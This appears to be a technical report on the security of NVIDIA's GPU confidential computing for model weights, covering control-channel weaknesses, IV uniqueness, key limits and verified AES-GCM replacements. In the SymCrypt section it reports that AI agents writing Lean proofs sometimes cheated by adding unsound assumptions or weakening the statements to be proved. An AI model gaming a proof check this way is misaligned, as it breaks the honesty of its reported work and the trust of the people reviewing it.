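When a program frees GPU memory, the driver tells SEC2 to overwrite it with zeros. The driver splits a large area into chunks and signs the command for each one, but it does not encrypt the commands, so a host can see that the driver is erasing memory. SEC2 reports its progress through semaphores, which are counters in shared memory that the host can change.

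Of all the control findings, this one comes closest to exposing the weights, because freed memory may still contain them. A false completion signal could make the driver treat memory as clean before SEC2 has erased it. That alone would not give the host any weights, because the memory stays inside the protected region. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 also deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the region becomes visible on the system bus. The danger would more likely be to programs that use the GPU one after another inside the same CVM.

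### The paths that carry weights

Two of the six paths that Gu and colleagues examined can carry weights to the GPU. One is the UVM driver's path, which programs that use unified memory presumably take. Its weakness is in SEC2's queue and doesn't expose the weights.

Most programs use ordinary CUDA copies, and Gu and colleagues mark that path "unknown" for both confidentiality and integrity. They list five kinds of data that CUDA has to protect: weights and other user data, the code of GPU programs, the arguments passed to those programs, their launch settings, and the command queues. For each kind, they reasoned about what the driver should do for the system to be secure. An auditor can use the results as a checklist, but they are weak evidence that CUDA meets these requirements.

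The evidence is better for the weights than for the other four kinds. Tan and colleagues' experiment tied the weights to the OpenSSL calls on the H100. Asad and Grunseid later counted such calls on a B200 with driver 595.71.05. While 8.25 gibibytes moved from the GPU to the CPU, OpenSSL's decryption function ran 17,505 times and processed 8.44 gibibytes, or about 517 kilobytes per call, which matches the size of the bounce buffers. Weights load in the opposite direction, and Asad and Grunseid say that they audit no security property, but their count shows that bulk data still goes through AES-GCM in software in a 2026 driver.

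Descriptions of the system often claim more than this. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the cost of running language models in confidential computing, states that the system encrypts and authenticates all command buffers, GPU programs and data transfers over PCIe. Gu and colleagues' findings contradict this for SEC2's set-up commands and for the scrubbing commands, which the driver signs but does not encrypt. Nobody outside NVIDIA has confirmed the claim for CUDA's command queues.

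**What transfer sizes reveal about weights.** A host can add up the ciphertext that passes through the bounce buffer. A model with 8 billion parameters stored in two bytes each produces about 16 gigabytes, so anyone who guesses the number format can estimate the number of parameters. If a program copies each layer separately, the copy sizes may also show where layers begin and end. Gu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that reconstructed models from unencrypted traffic on the memory and PCIe buses, and consider such attacks harder now that both are encrypted.

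Timing a large copy reveals little beyond its length, which an observer can already see. Asad and Grunseid found that transfers of a megabyte or more take about 0.1 nanoseconds per byte, so their duration depends mostly on their length. For transfers of 64 kilobytes or less, a fixed set-up time of 3 to 6 microseconds dominates, so duration reveals less about size.

None of this reveals the value of a weight, as long as the encryption code takes the same time whatever the data. A company serving a model with a published architecture therefore gives away almost nothing. A company with a secret architecture would have to hide it some other way, for example by padding its copies to a common size.

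Asad and Grunseid report that, as a precaution against timing attacks, NVIDIA restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers in confidential computing mode, to the point that the usual CUDA timing function can return negative durations. This makes it harder for a program on the GPU to time another program, but it doesn't stop a host from doing so with its own clock.

**Several GPUs.** Weights may also travel between GPUs over a link called NVLink. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode lets one CVM use several H100s, but according to Gu and colleagues it encrypts only the PCIe traffic and leaves NVLink in plaintext for speed. Copying weights from one GPU to another over NVLink therefore sends them unencrypted, which loading each GPU's share from the CVM avoids. Blackwell systems also encrypt NVLink traffic, and Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead.

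### Why a proof of AES-GCM would repair none of this

Every finding above would still hold if the AES-GCM code in OpenSSL and the kernel-mode driver were replaced with a version proven functionally correct.

- The queue positions, SEC2's pointers, the completion signals and the 1,042 readable registers never pass through the cipher. A theorem about a function does not cover data that no one gives to it.
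- The scrubbing commands are in plaintext because the driver signs them with HMAC and does not encrypt them. Correct encryption code would not change that choice.
- Correct decryption has to accept a recorded message if the receiver uses the original IV, because the tag is valid. Only the receiver's own count can reject it.
- The standard fixes the ciphertext's length, so a correct implementation reveals it. Proofs about timing usually treat the length as public, so code can pass such a proof and still take longer for 4,096 bytes than for 256.

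A proof about the cipher would still help to protect the weights, since their secrecy depends on the cipher's code. For the control traffic, someone would have to prove a property of the whole exchange, for example that the GSP runs each call exactly once and in the order the driver sent them. That proof needs a model of the driver, the host and the firmware, and only NVIDIA has the firmware's source. Its writer would also have to state which header fields the GSP trusts, and the proof would fail if the GSP trusted a field the host can change.

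CENSUS notes that the GPU's attestation report covers the firmware the GPU runs but not the kernel-mode driver in the CVM. If an attacker has swapped the driver, a verified cipher inside it protects nothing, so the CVM's owner has to check the driver through the CPU's attestation.

### Suggested fixes and NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues propose a fix for most of the weaknesses they found:

| Where | Does it touch weights? | Suggested fix |
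|---|---|---|
| Registers in BAR0 | Not known to | NVIDIA documents the readable registers and why the host needs them |
| Remote procedure calls | No, control traffic only | Encrypt the queues' metadata as well as the contents |
| Small GSP transfers | No, too little data | Equal timing for all transfers, or random delays |
| Memory faults | No, control traffic only | None; they rate the risk as low |
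| SEC2's queue in the UVM driver | Helps to set up copies that may carry weights | Encrypt the queue, its pointer and its completion signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Erases memory that may contain weights | Stronger protection for the commands and completion signals |
| CUDA | Yes, normally carries them | None; the code is closed |

Encrypting a queue position might not be enough, because a host could replace the current encrypted value with an old one. The driver would also need to authenticate the position together with a counter. The UVM driver avoids this problem for its launch channels by keeping their queues inside the protected region.

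SEC2's completion signals are harder to fix because SEC2 cannot encrypt. NVIDIA would have to either change SEC2 or send the signals through an engine that can encrypt, as the launch channels do. Gu and colleagues say it is unclear why SEC2 cannot encrypt and ask NVIDIA to explain.

The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's Product Security Incident Response Team. Both the 2026 paper and an earlier version of the work, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), state this. The 2026 paper mentions no reply from NVIDIA.

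Later driver releases have dedicated scrubbing keys, which improves key separation. However, when Gu and colleagues examined the driver, it did not yet use the encryption key, so the commands were still sent in plaintext.

According to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, driver release 580 added support for several CVMs on one server, each with its own H100, but kept the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid tested a newer driver but measured only speed, so their results don't show whether NVIDIA has since protected the queue metadata.

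Anyone can check part of this, because the published drivers contain the CPU's half of the call queue, the UVM channels and the scrubbing commands. Operators should check the release they have installed. Installing a newer release can cause problems. When CENSUS installed driver 565 instead of the 550 release specified in NVIDIA's deployment guide, the CVM's kernel crashed.

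## Keep IVs unique and keys within their limits

Correct AES-GCM code cannot protect the weights if the driver repeats an IV under the same key. The sender can choose IVs at random, with a tiny chance of a repeat, or by counting. NVIDIA chose counting. In the release notes for the H100's first general release of confidential computing, NVIDIA (2024) promises "non-repeating, deterministic IVs", each 96 bits long.

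### How the CPU and the GPU keep count

According to Gu and colleagues, each channel keeps one IV per direction and advances it after every encryption or decryption.

Suppose the CPU has sent eleven messages on a channel, so both ends are ready for message 12. The host replaces message 12 in the bounce buffer with a recorded copy of message 7 and its tag. The copy engine decrypts with the IV for message 12, but the tag of message 7 depends on a different IV, so the check fails. It also fails if the host swaps messages 12 and 13, or withholds one message and delivers the next. Counting messages therefore ensures that the receiver accepts each bulk data message only once and in order.

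The CPU must also encrypt messages in the order the GPU will decrypt them, because the decryption command contains no IV. If a driver gets the order wrong, the transfer fails but doesn't expose anything.

Data returning from the GPU needs more care because the host could try to mislead the CPU about which IV the GPU used. In the code shown in *机密计算*, the UVM driver avoids this by recording the GPU's next IV before the GPU encrypts each page, then decrypting the page with that record. The GPU also writes its IV to system memory set up by `dummy_iv_mem_init`, but the driver's decryption function uses the recorded IV, so changing the GPU's copy would not affect decryption. Recording one IV per page also lets the driver decrypt pages out of order.

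### What keeps two channels apart

Channels on one logical copy engine share a key. If their IVs contained only a message count and two channels started counting from zero, their first messages would have the same IV. The 96-bit IV must therefore include a part that differs between channels. This part also stops the host from replaying message 7 of one channel as message 7 of another.

NVIDIA's release notes describe the IV as belonging to a "virtual copy engine", which would make such a part unnecessary. The driver's interface instead supports Gu and colleagues' account, because its initialisation function creates one encryption context for each secure channel, and the context lasts exactly as long as the channel.

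According to the comments on this interface, one function "rotates" a channel's IV for one direction of transfer, on the CPU and the GPU together. The channel must be idle, and the receiver must have decrypted everything already sent. The driver may call the function at any value of the IV's message counter, but the call returns an error if the rotation would itself overflow a counter. An IV therefore seems to consist of a message counter and another part that rotation changes. Dworkin's standard suggests a comparable layout, with 32 bits that identify the sender followed by a 64-bit counter. The driver's source should show how NVIDIA sets the part that separates channels, probably in the file `ccsl.c`, which NVIDIA added when it introduced confidential computing.

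An auditor reading that file should check what happens when a channel closes. In 2024, NVIDIA limited CUDA to 18 contexts at a time (a context is a program's working state on the GPU) because the system supported only a fixed number of secure copy-engine channels. But a server that starts and stops programs all day opens many more channels than that fixed number, and the key stays in use after they close. If a new channel reused the identifying part of a closed channel's IVs and restarted the counter, it would repeat those IVs. The driver has to give each new channel an identifying value that no earlier channel has had under the same key.

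### What stops a counter from wrapping

A counter that passes its maximum returns to zero and starts repeating IVs. To prevent this, the functions in the published interface return an error when the next encryption or decryption would overflow the counter. The function that records the GPU's next IV makes the same check, so encryption on the GPU is also covered. Another function returns the number of messages left before the counter runs out.

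The UVM driver's encryption wrapper checks for errors only with an assertion, a test that stops the program if a condition is false, and returns nothing to its caller. According to a comment, the encryption call fails when a 64-bit counter overflows, and "This is not supposed to happen". C programmers often leave assertions out of release builds. If NVIDIA does so here, the driver would continue with a bounce buffer that it had not encrypted. No IV would repeat, and the GPU should reject the stale contents, but a proof that the driver is correct would have to cover this case.

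The interface also lets a caller reserve an IV and use it later. According to NVIDIA's *uvm_conf_computing.h*, as copied on a public code mirror, an IV becomes invalid after the encryption that uses it. The driver enforces this with a "freshness bit" in the IV structure, which it sets when the caller reserves the IV and clears when the IV is used to encrypt. But the caller holds this structure, so it could presumably copy it before encrypting and use the same IV twice. NVIDIA claims only that the bit prevents accidental reuse.

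Message length is easier to check. The interface accepts at most 2^32 − 1 bytes per message, about 4.3 gigabytes, so the block counter within a message cannot overflow. But the wrapper takes the length as a `size_t`, normally 64 bits on these servers, and passes it to a 32-bit parameter, which would silently truncate a larger value. The page-by-page copy never comes near this limit, but a proof should state the limit as a condition on callers.

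### The invariant a proof must establish

An invariant is a property that holds in every state a program can reach. Here it is short: **for as long as a session key exists, nobody encrypts two different messages under it with the same IV.** A proof would need four facts about the code:

1. No two channels that use the same key ever have the same identifying part, even if one closes before the other opens.
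2. Within a channel, every encryption uses a higher count than the one before it, and the driver stops at the maximum.
3. A count returns to its starting value only after the key has changed.
4. An IV is spent as soon as any ciphertext made with it reaches shared memory, even if the transfer then fails.

Without the lock around the UVM driver's encryption call, two threads could read the same count and encrypt two different pages with the same IV, which would break the rule that counts must rise.

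The rule on spent IVs matters most for systems that encrypt weights ahead of time, as Tan and colleagues did to hide the encryption overhead. Such a system has to predict which data the program will send next, and with which IV. If the prediction is wrong, the system must encrypt other data with that IV. This is safe only if the discarded ciphertext never left private memory, because the host would otherwise have two ciphertexts made with the same keystream.

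The CVM keeps the counts in its private memory, so the proof also has to assume that the CPU's isolation prevents the host from restoring an old copy of that memory.

Loading weights requires only part of the proof, because only the CPU encrypts in that direction. A miscount on the GPU would make a transfer fail but could not repeat an IV. An outsider could attempt the proof for the UVM driver from its published source, but in an ordinary CUDA copy a closed library counts the IVs. Programs in the same CVM share a user-mode key if they have channels on the same engine, so one faulty process could reuse another's IV.

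An outsider could test the CUDA library by extending the method of Tan and colleagues and of Gu and colleagues to record the key and IV of every OpenSSL call. This would catch a repeated key-IV pair during the recording, but it could not show that a repeat never happens.

### How much data one key can protect

Even with unique IVs, a key protects slightly less well with every block it encrypts, because AES under one key never produces the same output for two different inputs. Its keystream blocks therefore never repeat, whereas truly random blocks occasionally would. An attacker who knows some of the plaintext can compute the corresponding keystream and look for repeats. Finding none among a great many blocks is slight evidence that the keystream came from AES and not from a random source.

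Cryptographers call the strength of this evidence the attacker's advantage. Among σ blocks there are about σ²/2 pairs, and two random blocks match with probability 1/2^128, so:

advantage ≈ σ² / 2^129

Günther's draft on usage limits uses nearly the same expression and adds the number of messages to σ. The expression measures an attacker's ability to tell ciphertext from random bits, which is much easier than reading a weight. For any two blocks, an attacker learns only that the XOR of the plaintexts differs from the XOR of the ciphertexts, which rules out one of 2^128 possible values.

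A model with 70 billion parameters stored in two bytes each has 140 gigabytes of weights, or 8.75 billion AES blocks (about 2^33). Loading it once under one key gives an attacker an advantage of 2^66 / 2^129 = 2^−63. The advantage grows with the square of the amount of data encrypted, so a thousand loads under the same key, about 2^43 blocks, increase it about a million times to 2^−43, or about one in nine trillion.

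The example is deliberately pessimistic. These weights do not fit on one H100, so either the model needs at least two GPUs, each with its own keys, or the CPU has to send some of the weights repeatedly. The driver may also spread copies over several logical engines, which divides the data among more keys.

The number of IVs depends on how the driver divides the weights. Pieces of 2 mebibytes (2,097,152 bytes) need about 67,000 IVs per load. The table compares this with the UVM driver's pages and with the average call that Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200, although they measured transfers in the other direction. The last column assumes that one channel carries all the weights and that its counter has only 32 bits.

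| Message size | IVs for one load of 140 GB | Loads before a 32-bit counter runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bytes | 34 million | about 125 |
| 517 kilobytes | 270,000 | about 16,000 |
| 2 mebibytes | 67,000 | about 64,000 |

Whether a counter could run out in practice depends on its width. At the 5.83 gigabytes per second that Tan and colleagues measured, a driver continuously sending 4,096-byte pages would use up a 32-bit counter in about 50 minutes and a 64-bit counter in about 400,000 years. The UVM driver's comment and the header's description of the counter for memory faults both mention 64 bits. Yet NVIDIA warned its customers that IVs could run out and wrote functions to query and rotate them, which would be odd if every counter were that wide. The copy engines' message counters may well be shorter.

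### How this compares with NIST's limits

Besides capping a single message at 64 gigabytes, Dworkin's standard sets two limits that matter here. The probability that an IV repeats under one key must not exceed 2^−32. A sender may also encrypt at most 2^32 messages under one key, unless it uses only 96-bit IVs built by counting, in which case the limit is the number of distinct values the counter can take.

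NVIDIA's design depends on this exemption if programs load weights through unified memory. A thousand loads in 4,096-byte pages use about 34 billion IVs, eight times the limit for random IVs. The same loads in 2-mebibyte pieces use 67 million, which is within the limit.

The standard's 2^−32 limit applies to the probability of a repeated IV, not to the advantage calculated above. A working counter never repeats an IV, but a faulty one can make a repeat certain, so keeping the advantage far below its limit doesn't compensate for a counting bug.

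NIST had not finished revising the standard by the summer of 2026, so the 2007 limits remain the ones to check against.

### Rotating the keys

Key rotation replaces a session key while the CVM keeps running, which lets the counters restart safely and reduces the attacker's advantage. If the driver changed the key after every load in the example, a thousand loads would give a combined advantage of about 1,000 × 2^−63, or 2^−53, instead of 2^−43. Rotation also limits how much recorded traffic an attacker could decrypt with one stolen session key.

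The first general release, with driver 550.54.15, did not rotate keys. NVIDIA warned that someone controlling the host could record ciphertext and try to break it or the key. It advised customers to read the research on heavily used AES keys and decide how much attacker advantage they could tolerate. When a channel's IVs ran out, transfers failed and the application crashed, which is the right outcome for secrecy because continuing would mean reusing IVs. The only remedy was to restart the CVM, which creates new keys.

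Support was still incomplete in driver release 580, whose notes NVIDIA (2025) published in August of that year:

| Mode | Key rotation in release 580 |
|---|---|
| One H100 per CVM | Apparently supported |
| Eight H100s in Protected PCIe mode | Not supported; running out of IVs crashes the application |
| One Blackwell B200 per CVM | Not supported |
| One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell per CVM | Not supported |

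The entry for the single H100 is an inference. NVIDIA tells users to rotate keys often "in supported modes" and no longer lists missing rotation as a problem for that mode. NVIDIA has since released newer drivers, so operators should check the notes for the version they run.

Where key rotation works, the operator can choose when it happens. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*, a reference page for its GPU management library, lists structures for reading and setting the rotation threshold, which is an "attacker advantage" between a permitted minimum and maximum. The page names the constants for these two limits but doesn't give their values, so an operator has to look them up in the library's header file. It also doesn't give the formula for converting an advantage into an amount of data.

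The σ²/2^129 approximation gives a rough idea of what such a setting would mean:

| Highest advantage allowed | Data under one key | Loads of 140 GB | Time at 5.83 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−60 | 0.39 terabytes | 2 | about a minute |
| 2^−50 | 12 terabytes | 88 | 36 minutes |
| 2^−40 | 400 terabytes | 2,800 | 19 hours |
| 2^−32 | 6.4 petabytes | 45,000 | 13 days |

A server that loads a model once and then answers requests would take a long time to reach even the 2^−50 row. But a server that keeps weights in CPU memory and streams them to the GPU for every request could reach it within an hour. Operators of Blackwell GPUs on release 580 can use the same figures to decide how often to restart their CVMs.

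To apply the threshold, the driver needs to know how much data each key has encrypted in total across the channels that share it. The kernel-mode driver does not encrypt ordinary copies, so it needs a figure from the closed library or the GPU. If that figure were too low, the driver would rotate the key too late and the attacker's advantage would exceed the operator's limit.

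## Replace the CPU's AES-GCM code with a verified implementation

In an ordinary weight copy, the CUDA driver uses OpenSSL for the AES-GCM arithmetic, and whoever sets up the CVM chooses which OpenSSL it contains. They could install a formally verified implementation instead, without NVIDIA's help. A machine-checked proof would then cover the step that encrypts the weights.

A small closed library from NVIDIA connects the driver to OpenSSL. Asad and Grunseid call it a PKCS#11 provider, after a standard interface for cryptographic devices. According to NVIDIA's description, quoted in an Arch Linux bug report from the time the library was introduced, *nvidia-utils 535.86.05 missing new cryptography library wrappers*, the library has one version for OpenSSL 3 and one for OpenSSL 1.1, and the driver tries the OpenSSL 3 version first. Both link dynamically to the system's copy of OpenSSL, so the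 program finds OpenSSL's functions in a separate file when it runs. Static linking would have copied the functions into NVIDIA's own binary, and outsiders could have replaced them only by altering that binary.

To encrypt a message with OpenSSL, a program makes calls to set the key and the IV, pass the data to `EVP_EncryptUpdate` in one or more pieces, end the message with `EVP_EncryptFinal_ex` and fetch the tag. Tan and colleagues name only `EVP_EncryptUpdate` in their account of the CUDA driver, but a replacement has to supply all of these calls, because the tag depends on the key, the IV and every piece of data.

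### Where AES-GCM software goes wrong

GHASH is slow if a program follows the standard's formula literally, because each multiplication needs the result of the one before. Programmers rearrange the formula to avoid the wait. For two blocks:

((Y0 XOR X1) · H XOR X2) · H = (Y0 XOR X1) · H^2 XOR X2 · H

The two multiplications on the right don't depend on each other, so the processor can overlap them. Fast code does this for several blocks at once, using precomputed powers of H. It also postpones the reduction, the step that brings a product back to 128 bits, and interleaves AES instructions for later blocks. A mistake in this arithmetic may produce a wrong tag for only a few inputs, which random tests could easily miss.

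Gueron and Krasnov found such a mistake in 2013 and described it in *The Fragility of AES-GCM Authentication Algorithm*. OpenSSL's developers had just added a faster GHASH to their development code, and it sometimes computed wrong tags. Wrong tags could make genuine messages fail, but Gueron and Krasnov showed that an attacker could also have used the error to forge messages, because GHASH is a polynomial in H. The developers fixed the code before an official release included it.

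Another mistake, CVE-2023-5363, did reach users in OpenSSL 3.0 and 3.1, and OpenSSL's developers announced it in October 2023. If a program asked for an IV of unusual length in a certain way, OpenSSL applied the new length too late and could cut the IV short. Two messages whose IVs differed only in the missing part would then have shared an IV. NVIDIA's channel uses 96-bit IVs, the default length, so this flaw should not have affected it. The cipher's arithmetic was correct, so a proof about the inner loops of AES-GCM would not have found the problem.

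Processing data in pieces is another source of errors. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes one in the SHA-3 code of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. A program that requested all its output at once got the right bytes, but one that requested it in several pieces got some wrong bytes if a piece began partway through a 64-bit word. The researchers found the bug because they could not complete their proof for the misaligned case. Microsoft's developers found it independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations, so testing can catch such errors too. `EVP_EncryptUpdate` also accepts a message in pieces and must track partial blocks between calls.

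If the software computes a wrong tag while loading weights, the copy engine rejects the block and the load fails. If it computes a wrong keystream but a tag that matches the resulting ciphertext, the GPU accepts the block and calculates with corrupted weights. If it leaves plaintext in the bounce buffer, the host can read the weights whatever the GPU does. A proof that the whole call is functionally correct and memory-safe rules out all three errors.

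### What the available proofs cover

*EverCrypt* (Protzenko, Parno and colleagues, 2019) describes a library written together with its proofs. A single interface lets a program choose between algorithms, and the library chooses between implementations of the same algorithm. According to Microsoft's project page, EverCrypt has more than 124,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs, from which the tools produce 29,000 lines of C and 14,000 lines of assembly.

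EverCrypt's AES-GCM code comes from Vale, a language for writing assembly code with proofs. The programmer writes the processor instructions along with statements about what must be true before and after them. F*, a proof tool, then checks that the instructions compute what the finite-field formulas specify. The proofs also cover memory safety and timing that depends on secrets. The code needs the AES-NI instructions, which perform a round of AES; PCLMULQDQ, which does the multiplication that GHASH uses; and the AVX instructions, which work on wide registers. The proofs assume that F* and its solver are sound and that Vale's model of each instruction matches the chip.

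EverCrypt takes a whole message and returns the ciphertext and tag in one call, so the proof covers the complete operation. But its functions have different names and arguments from OpenSSL's, so somebody would have to write an adapter, which the proof would not cover.

**AWS-LC** is Amazon's cryptographic library, which it derived from BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL. Amazon chose to verify code that was already in use. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, by Boston, Breese and colleagues, proves that AWS-LC's C and x86 assembly code for AES-256-GCM is memory safe and functionally correct. The paper describes this code as identical to BoringSSL's and very similar to OpenSSL's. Of these proofs, it is the closest to the code that the CUDA driver calls now, but it does not cover OpenSSL itself.

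The verification tool SAW runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. This produces a formula for the output, and a solver checks that it always equals the formula in a written specification. According to AWS (2024), SAW reads x86 code after assembly, but reads C code in the intermediate form that a compiler produces before machine code. The proof of the C code therefore assumes that the compiler translates this form into machine code correctly. The proof also assumes that the basic memory functions work.

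SAW originally required a known number of iterations for each loop, so the proof covered only selected message lengths. The calls that Asad and Grunseid counted averaged 517 kilobytes, or about 32,000 AES blocks, much longer than such a proof can easily handle. A later change to the proofs, *Add unbounded AES-GCM verification, isolate newer SAW from other proofs*, removes the restriction, but it needs a newer version of SAW than the project's other proofs used. An auditor should check which proof covers the release they intend to install. AWS publishes the proofs with instructions for rerunning them, so anyone can do this. According to *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, Amazon also reruns the proofs for every proposed change to the library.

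The AWS-LC proof covers five functions with OpenSSL's names, including `EVP_CipherInit_ex`, `EVP_EncryptUpdate` and `EVP_EncryptFinal_ex`, but not the function that programs normally use to fetch the tag. The proof also applies only to the code for Intel processors from the Sandy Bridge to the Skylake generation, and both Tan and colleagues and Gu and colleagues tested the H100 on servers with newer processors. Those processors have VAES, instructions that process several AES blocks at once, so a library may choose faster code that the proof does not cover. Libraries descended from OpenSSL read a setting called `OPENSSL_ia32cap` that hides processor features from them. An operator could use it to keep AWS-LC on the verified code, though encryption would be slower.

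**SymCrypt.** Microsoft is moving SymCrypt from C and assembly to Rust, whose compiler prevents most memory errors. Ho and colleagues use a tool called Aeneas to translate the Rust code into mathematical functions in Lean, a proof assistant. They then prove in Lean that these functions match the standard and that the program never stops with a run-time error. For AES-GCM, they verified the AES code and the optimised inner loops that Microsoft is bringing into SymCrypt. They also joined these parts into a complete AES-GCM and verified it, but they call the joining code experimental and do not claim it is ready for production.

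AI agents wrote most of the proofs, and Lean's small checking program, the kernel, verified them. The agents sometimes tried to cheat by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the statement to be proved, so people had to review every main theorem, though they didn't have to read the proofs. For AES and GCM together, the formal version of the standards is 205 lines long, the Rust code has 3,194 lines and the proof scripts have 21,815. Ho and colleagues estimate that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust. At that price, an outside group could verify an AES-GCM implementation of this size for about ten thousand dollars, plus the time of experts who can check the theorems.

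The proofs rely on the Rust compiler, the translation tools and written descriptions of the processor's instructions. The researchers assumed without proof that PCLMULQDQ and an AES round behave as the manufacturers' manuals describe. They did not model VAES, and their proofs do not cover timing. Microsoft uses other tools to check the compiled programs for timing leaks, but Ho and colleagues say this gives only informal protection. So far they have published proofs for SHA-3 and ML-KEM, a post-quantum algorithm, and they plan to release more.

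**libcrux** is a Rust library known for its verified post-quantum code. According to a copy of its documentation on Rust Digger, an early release included EverCrypt's AES-GCM, but nobody had yet proved that EverCrypt's specification of AES-GCM agreed with libcrux's own. Ho and colleagues list only SHA-3, ML-KEM and parts of another post-quantum algorithm, ML-DSA, as verified in libcrux, so the AES-GCM code they timed apparently has no proof.

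They compared the speeds on one Intel Skylake processor with 16-kilobyte messages. The table uses their results for all but AWS-LC.

| Library | Properties proved for AES-GCM | Whole call? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EverCrypt | Correctness, memory safety, no secret-dependent timing | Yes, through its own interface | 20–40% faster than SymCrypt's C version, like OpenSSL |
| AWS-LC | Correctness, memory safety | Yes, except for fetching the tag | About 4 GB/s for comparable BoringSSL code on another processor |
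| SymCrypt in Rust | Correctness, safety, no run-time errors | Only in experimental code | About 89% of SymCrypt's C version |
| libcrux | None reported for the current code | No | 6 to 12 times slower |

### Criticism of verified libraries

Some of the criticism comes from people who built these libraries, since four of the ten researchers behind the SymCrypt work also worked on EverCrypt. One of the four, Antoine Delignat-Lavaud, gave the 2023 talk with NVIDIA's Phil Rogers about how the H100's encryption works. The SymCrypt researchers write that product engineers distrust code generated by a proof tool, fearing that they could not maintain it. They also report that companies that adopted EverCrypt often kept their own unverified code for detecting processor features and choosing an implementation. A mistake in that code could select the wrong routine, and EverCrypt's proof would not cover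 it.

*Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* accepts that EverCrypt can match hand-tuned OpenSSL, but says that such libraries had not seen wide mainstream use as of 2021. EverCrypt's project page lists adoption in Linux, Firefox and the Tezos blockchain. These claims conflict less than they seem to, since a browser can use one verified algorithm from a library without adopting the rest. The paper's alternative is to verify code that engineers already maintain. Amazon has done this with C and assembly, and Microsoft is doing it with Rust.

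That approach has a weakness, because engineers keep changing the code. When Google added VAES code to BoringSSL, for example, no proof about the older code applied to the new routines. Amazon reruns its proofs automatically to catch such changes, but this works only for the processors and functions that the proofs cover.

### How fast the replacement has to be

A weight load consists of the time to encrypt the data and the time for everything else. Tan and colleagues found that copies to an H100 in confidential mode reached about 40 GB/s at most, even when the CPU had done all the encryption beforehand. If a core encrypts s gigabytes per second, loading 140 gigabytes should take about

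T = 140/s + 140/40 seconds

This assumes that the CPU does the encryption and the other work one after the other. The estimate fits later measurements on a B200 well. Asad and Grunseid found that one core could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s, for which the formula gives a load time of 13.6 seconds. They measured actual copies at 10.2 GB/s, and at that speed the load takes 13.7 seconds. Elsewhere in the paper they give a rate of 3.5 GB/s without explaining the difference, and at that rate the load would take 40 seconds.

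At the measured 5.83 GB/s, a load takes 24 seconds on the H100. Solving the formula for s shows that a replacement has to encrypt about 6.8 GB/s on one core to match the current code's speed on that server.

Google's BoringSSL change note *Add VAES + AVX2 optimized AES-GCM* reports that the library encrypted 16-kilobyte messages at 3.96 GB/s on an AMD Zen 3 processor before the change. The newer VAES instructions made encrypting long messages 80–85% faster. The older code is probably the kind that Boston and colleagues verified.

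| Encryption on one core | Speed | Time to load 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| BoringSSL without VAES, Zen 3 | 3.96 GB/s | 39 seconds |
| Speed needed to match Tan and colleagues' H100 measurement | 6.8 GB/s | 24 seconds |
| BoringSSL with VAES, Zen 3 | about 7.2 GB/s | 23 seconds |
| OpenSSL on the B200 server | 13.9 GB/s | 14 seconds |
| Encryption finished in advance | no limit | 3.5 seconds |
| Confidential computing off | none needed | 2.5 seconds |

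These times are only a guide because the processors differ, but verified code without VAES would probably add about 15 seconds to the load on the H100. A company that loads a model once would hardly notice, but a server that streams weights repeatedly would take that much longer for every 140 gigabytes.

Adding threads alone does not increase throughput, because the driver encrypts the data for each GPU on a single core. Asad and Grunseid measured 10.2 GB/s with one thread and with four, 7.8 GB/s with eight and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. To use more cores, software outside the driver has to encrypt the weights before CUDA needs them.

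The system that Tan and colleagues built, PipeLLM, does this. A program such as FlexGen, which runs models too large for the GPU, usually loads a model's layers in the same order every time. PipeLLM watches the copies and works in three steps:

1. It predicts which block the program will copy next and which IV the copy will use. It encrypts the block early, on several cores if necessary, and keeps the ciphertext in private memory.
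2. It makes the original data read-only. If the program changes the data, the processor raises a fault, and PipeLLM discards the outdated ciphertext.
3. When the program requests the copy, PipeLLM checks the address, length and IV. If they match, it supplies the finished ciphertext.

If a prediction is wrong and the IV PipeLLM chose is too high, it can still use the encrypted block by sending one-byte dummy copies until the count catches up. If the IV is too low, it has to encrypt the block again. In tests with vLLM, a program for serving language models, and a 30-billion-parameter model, confidential computing reduced performance by 33.3–52.8%. PipeLLM cut the loss to 5.2–14.2%. When the researchers made every order prediction wrong, performance fell by only another 8.3%.

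Ten cores running verified code at 4 GB/s each could supply the full 40 GB/s this way. But the host can see the dummy copies, so it can tell when the program is moving weights and how often the predictions fail. The replacement would choose IVs itself, so a proof of the IV invariant would also have to cover its predictions.

### Ways to install it

The verified code could go in a preloaded library, as in PipeLLM and Gu and colleagues' modified OpenSSL. PipeLLM intercepts the CUDA and OpenSSL calls with about 600 lines of code, so an adapter for a verified library could be small enough to review by hand. AWS-LC would probably need the smallest adapter, because its functions have the same names as OpenSSL's. An adapter for EverCrypt would have to collect the key, IV and data from separate OpenSSL calls and pass them on together. This is easy if CUDA passes each message to OpenSSL in one piece,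 and harder if it doesn't, because `EVP_EncryptUpdate` has to return ciphertext before the next piece arrives.

The verified code could be an **OpenSSL provider**, a separate module from which OpenSSL 3 can load algorithms. A configuration file determines which providers OpenSSL uses. SymCrypt already works this way on Azure Linux, Microsoft's version of Linux. This approach would not require intercepting calls or changing NVIDIA's library. It would not work with OpenSSL 1.1, or if NVIDIA's library specifically requests OpenSSL's built-in provider. An operator can check whether the library uses the new provider by logging the calls that reach it. The OpenSSL code that passes each call to the provider would remain unverified.

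Verified AES-GCM code in the kernel could protect copies that the UVM driver encrypts, but not ordinary CUDA copies, which are encrypted in the application's process. If the installed driver release uses the Linux kernel's cryptographic functions, an administrator can add a module with a higher priority than the standard AES-GCM code. If the driver has its own cryptographic library, someone outside NVIDIA can change the published source and rebuild the driver. In both cases, a CVM that accepts only signed kernel modules has to trust the new module's signature.

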